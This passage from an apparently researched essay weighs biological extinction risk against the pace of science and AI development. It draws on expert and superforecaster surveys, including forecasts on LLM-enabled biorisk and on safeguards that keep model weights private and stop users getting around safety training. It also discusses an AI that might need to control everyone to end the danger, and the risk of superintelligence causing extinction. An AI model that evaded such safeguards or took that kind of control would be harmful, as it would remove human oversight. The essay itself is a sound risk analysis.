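But a single extra year of science doesn't shorten the dangerous period, because it brings both the beginning and the end forward by one year. Only a lasting increase in pace shortens it. Suppose that the danger begins after 15 more units of research, and that each year there is a 2% chance that something outside biology ends it for good or prevents it from starting. The table shows the expected number of dangerous years, with and without the possibility that 50 further units of research would also end the danger.

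| What can end the danger | Normal pace | One extra year of science now | Ten times the pace throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only something outside biology | 36.6 years | 37.3 years | 48.0 years |
| Something outside biology or 50 units of research | 23.2 years | 23.7 years | 4.6 years |

Making research ten times faster lengthens the time in danger by almost a third if research can't end the danger, but shortens it by four fifths if research can. The experts forecast that risk will fall after 2050, which slightly supports the second case, though they didn't say how much of the fall would come from scientific progress.

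Science could also reduce the danger without ending it. The danger lasts about fifty years on average in Clancy's model, so one extra year of it increases the total extinction risk by about 2%. To compensate, a year of better science would have to make every later year 2% safer. Clancy estimates that a typical year of science reduces ordinary mortality by only 0.26%, so biology as a whole would probably fall well short of that, though research aimed at pandemics might not.

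### Forecasts made since ChatGPT

The tournament's forecasts are now dated. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. More recent surveys include direct questions about AI, but they cover smaller disasters.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% for 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

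Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 model had matched such a team by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Taken literally, the experts' forecast should then have been 1.5%.

But when Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters after o3 had matched the virologists, the median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after learning that AI had not clearly helped the beginners in the trial. The earlier survey involved different people and slightly different definitions, so the comparison doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. But the fivefold rise in that survey now looks more like a reaction to an alarming hypothetical than a reliable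 estimate of what the test result means. The forecasters also disagreed widely. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more.

Even the fivefold rise wouldn't reverse Clancy's result for ordinary mortality. An extra 1.2 percentage points a year would reach his lower break-even value only if the average epidemic killed about 11% of humanity, or almost 900 million people. The surveys were about epidemics thousands of times smaller, and they provide little evidence about extinction.

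The forecasts are more informative about alternatives to delay. The median expert in the 2025 study put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if two protections were also in place. The first is that AI companies keep their models' weights private and prevent users from getting around the safety training. The second is a law requiring DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore expected these measures to remove about nine tenths of the added risk without slowing biological research, provided that governments and companies carried them out properly.

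### Should the world hurry AI to end the danger?

Some people take the time of perils argument further and suggest that if a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any person) could end biological danger, perhaps the world should build it as soon as possible.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the basic argument about the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose two dangerous technologies are coming, one of them superintelligence. If the other comes first, humanity has to survive both. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can protect people from the other, so they face only one danger without help. This argument is sound if we assume that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. Bostrom didn't conclude that people should rush. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading guide to the book, he thought the risks of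 waiting in a world without advanced AI were low compared with the risk of creating it.

The tournament's figures support him. Bringing the AI's protection forward from 2048 to 2038 would avoid about ten years of biological extinction risk, which is 0.23 percentage points on the experts' figures and 0.0016 on the superforecasters'. The experts' answers implied a 5.1% chance of extinction by 2100 from everything except engineered pandemics, and the superforecasters' implied 0.9%. If all of that came from AI, hurrying would be safer only if it kept the AI risk below about 5.3% on the experts' view, or 0.902% on the superforecasters'. Having ten fewer years to prepare could easily push the risk above those levels.

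*Superintelligence 27* also notes that speed looks better to people who care only about those already alive, because advanced technology might save many who would otherwise die this century. About 0.75% of people die every year, roughly twenty times the added mortality that the experts' forecasts imply, so for someone with this view, ordinary illness and ageing are much stronger reasons to hurry than engineered pandemics.

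*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that AI will be able to speed up dangerous biology well before it can protect everyone, so the risk rises first. This is probably true, but it doesn't by itself count against hurrying. If AI develops slowly, the world still passes through the period when AI is good at biology but can't yet protect people, and may spend longer in it. Stopping AI for good would avoid that period, but according to the essay, people will probably learn how to make extinction-level pathogens within a hundred years even without AI.

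One of the essay's readers thought that its argument would also apply to the internet. He guessed that the internet had at least quadrupled the risk of malicious research by spreading information and connecting people with the same intentions, yet few would say that the world should have shut it down in 1995. A technology that raises a risk can still be worth having, since large benefits may outweigh even a quadrupling of a tiny risk. But the comparison doesn't show that the risk from AI is similarly small.

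The essay's strongest point is about the gap between AI that can accelerate biology and AI that can end the danger. A short gap means less biological risk, but it also leaves less time to make the AI safe. If there is a 10% chance that superintelligence causes extinction, and ten more years of preparation would halve it, the extra decade would remove 5 percentage points of AI risk and, on the experts' figures, add 0.23 points of biological risk. AI might make those years more dangerous than the experts expected in 2022, but the biological risk would have to be over twenty times their estimate before the shorter gap became safer. Nobody knows whether ten years would halve the risk from AI, but reducing it by a twentieth would be enough to justify the longer gap.

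One argument for an early start avoids some of this problem. *TheCentralArgument Map*, a diagram of the debate in Bostrom's book, includes the claim that society will prepare seriously for superintelligence only once work on it is under way. If so, waiting before that work begins achieves little. But the claim also implies that time is more valuable once capable AI exists. It therefore supports starting early and then going slowly, which would lengthen the gap that people worried about biology want to shorten.

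Finally, according to the essay, faster biology is safe only if people can't use the new knowledge, so AI probably couldn't remove the danger without controlling everyone. Putting a government in control of that AI would not be much better, the essay argues, even if voters could replace the government.

This is persuasive only if the goal is to remove the danger completely. In the 2025 forecasts, the experts expected safeguards that leave people free to do biology to remove most of the added risk from AI. Another reader suggested directing AI towards defence, such as detecting new hazards and monitoring for early signs of a weapons project, using narrow systems that outsiders could inspect. He thought this might gain a lot of time, but not an unlimited amount.

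Whether such measures are enough depends on how far ahead one looks. If they held the extinction risk at 0.01% a year, the total over a century would be about 1%. Someone concerned with the next few generations could accept that without putting an AI in charge of everyone. Someone who cares most about the very long future would need the annual risk to keep falling, but would have centuries to find ways to lower it.
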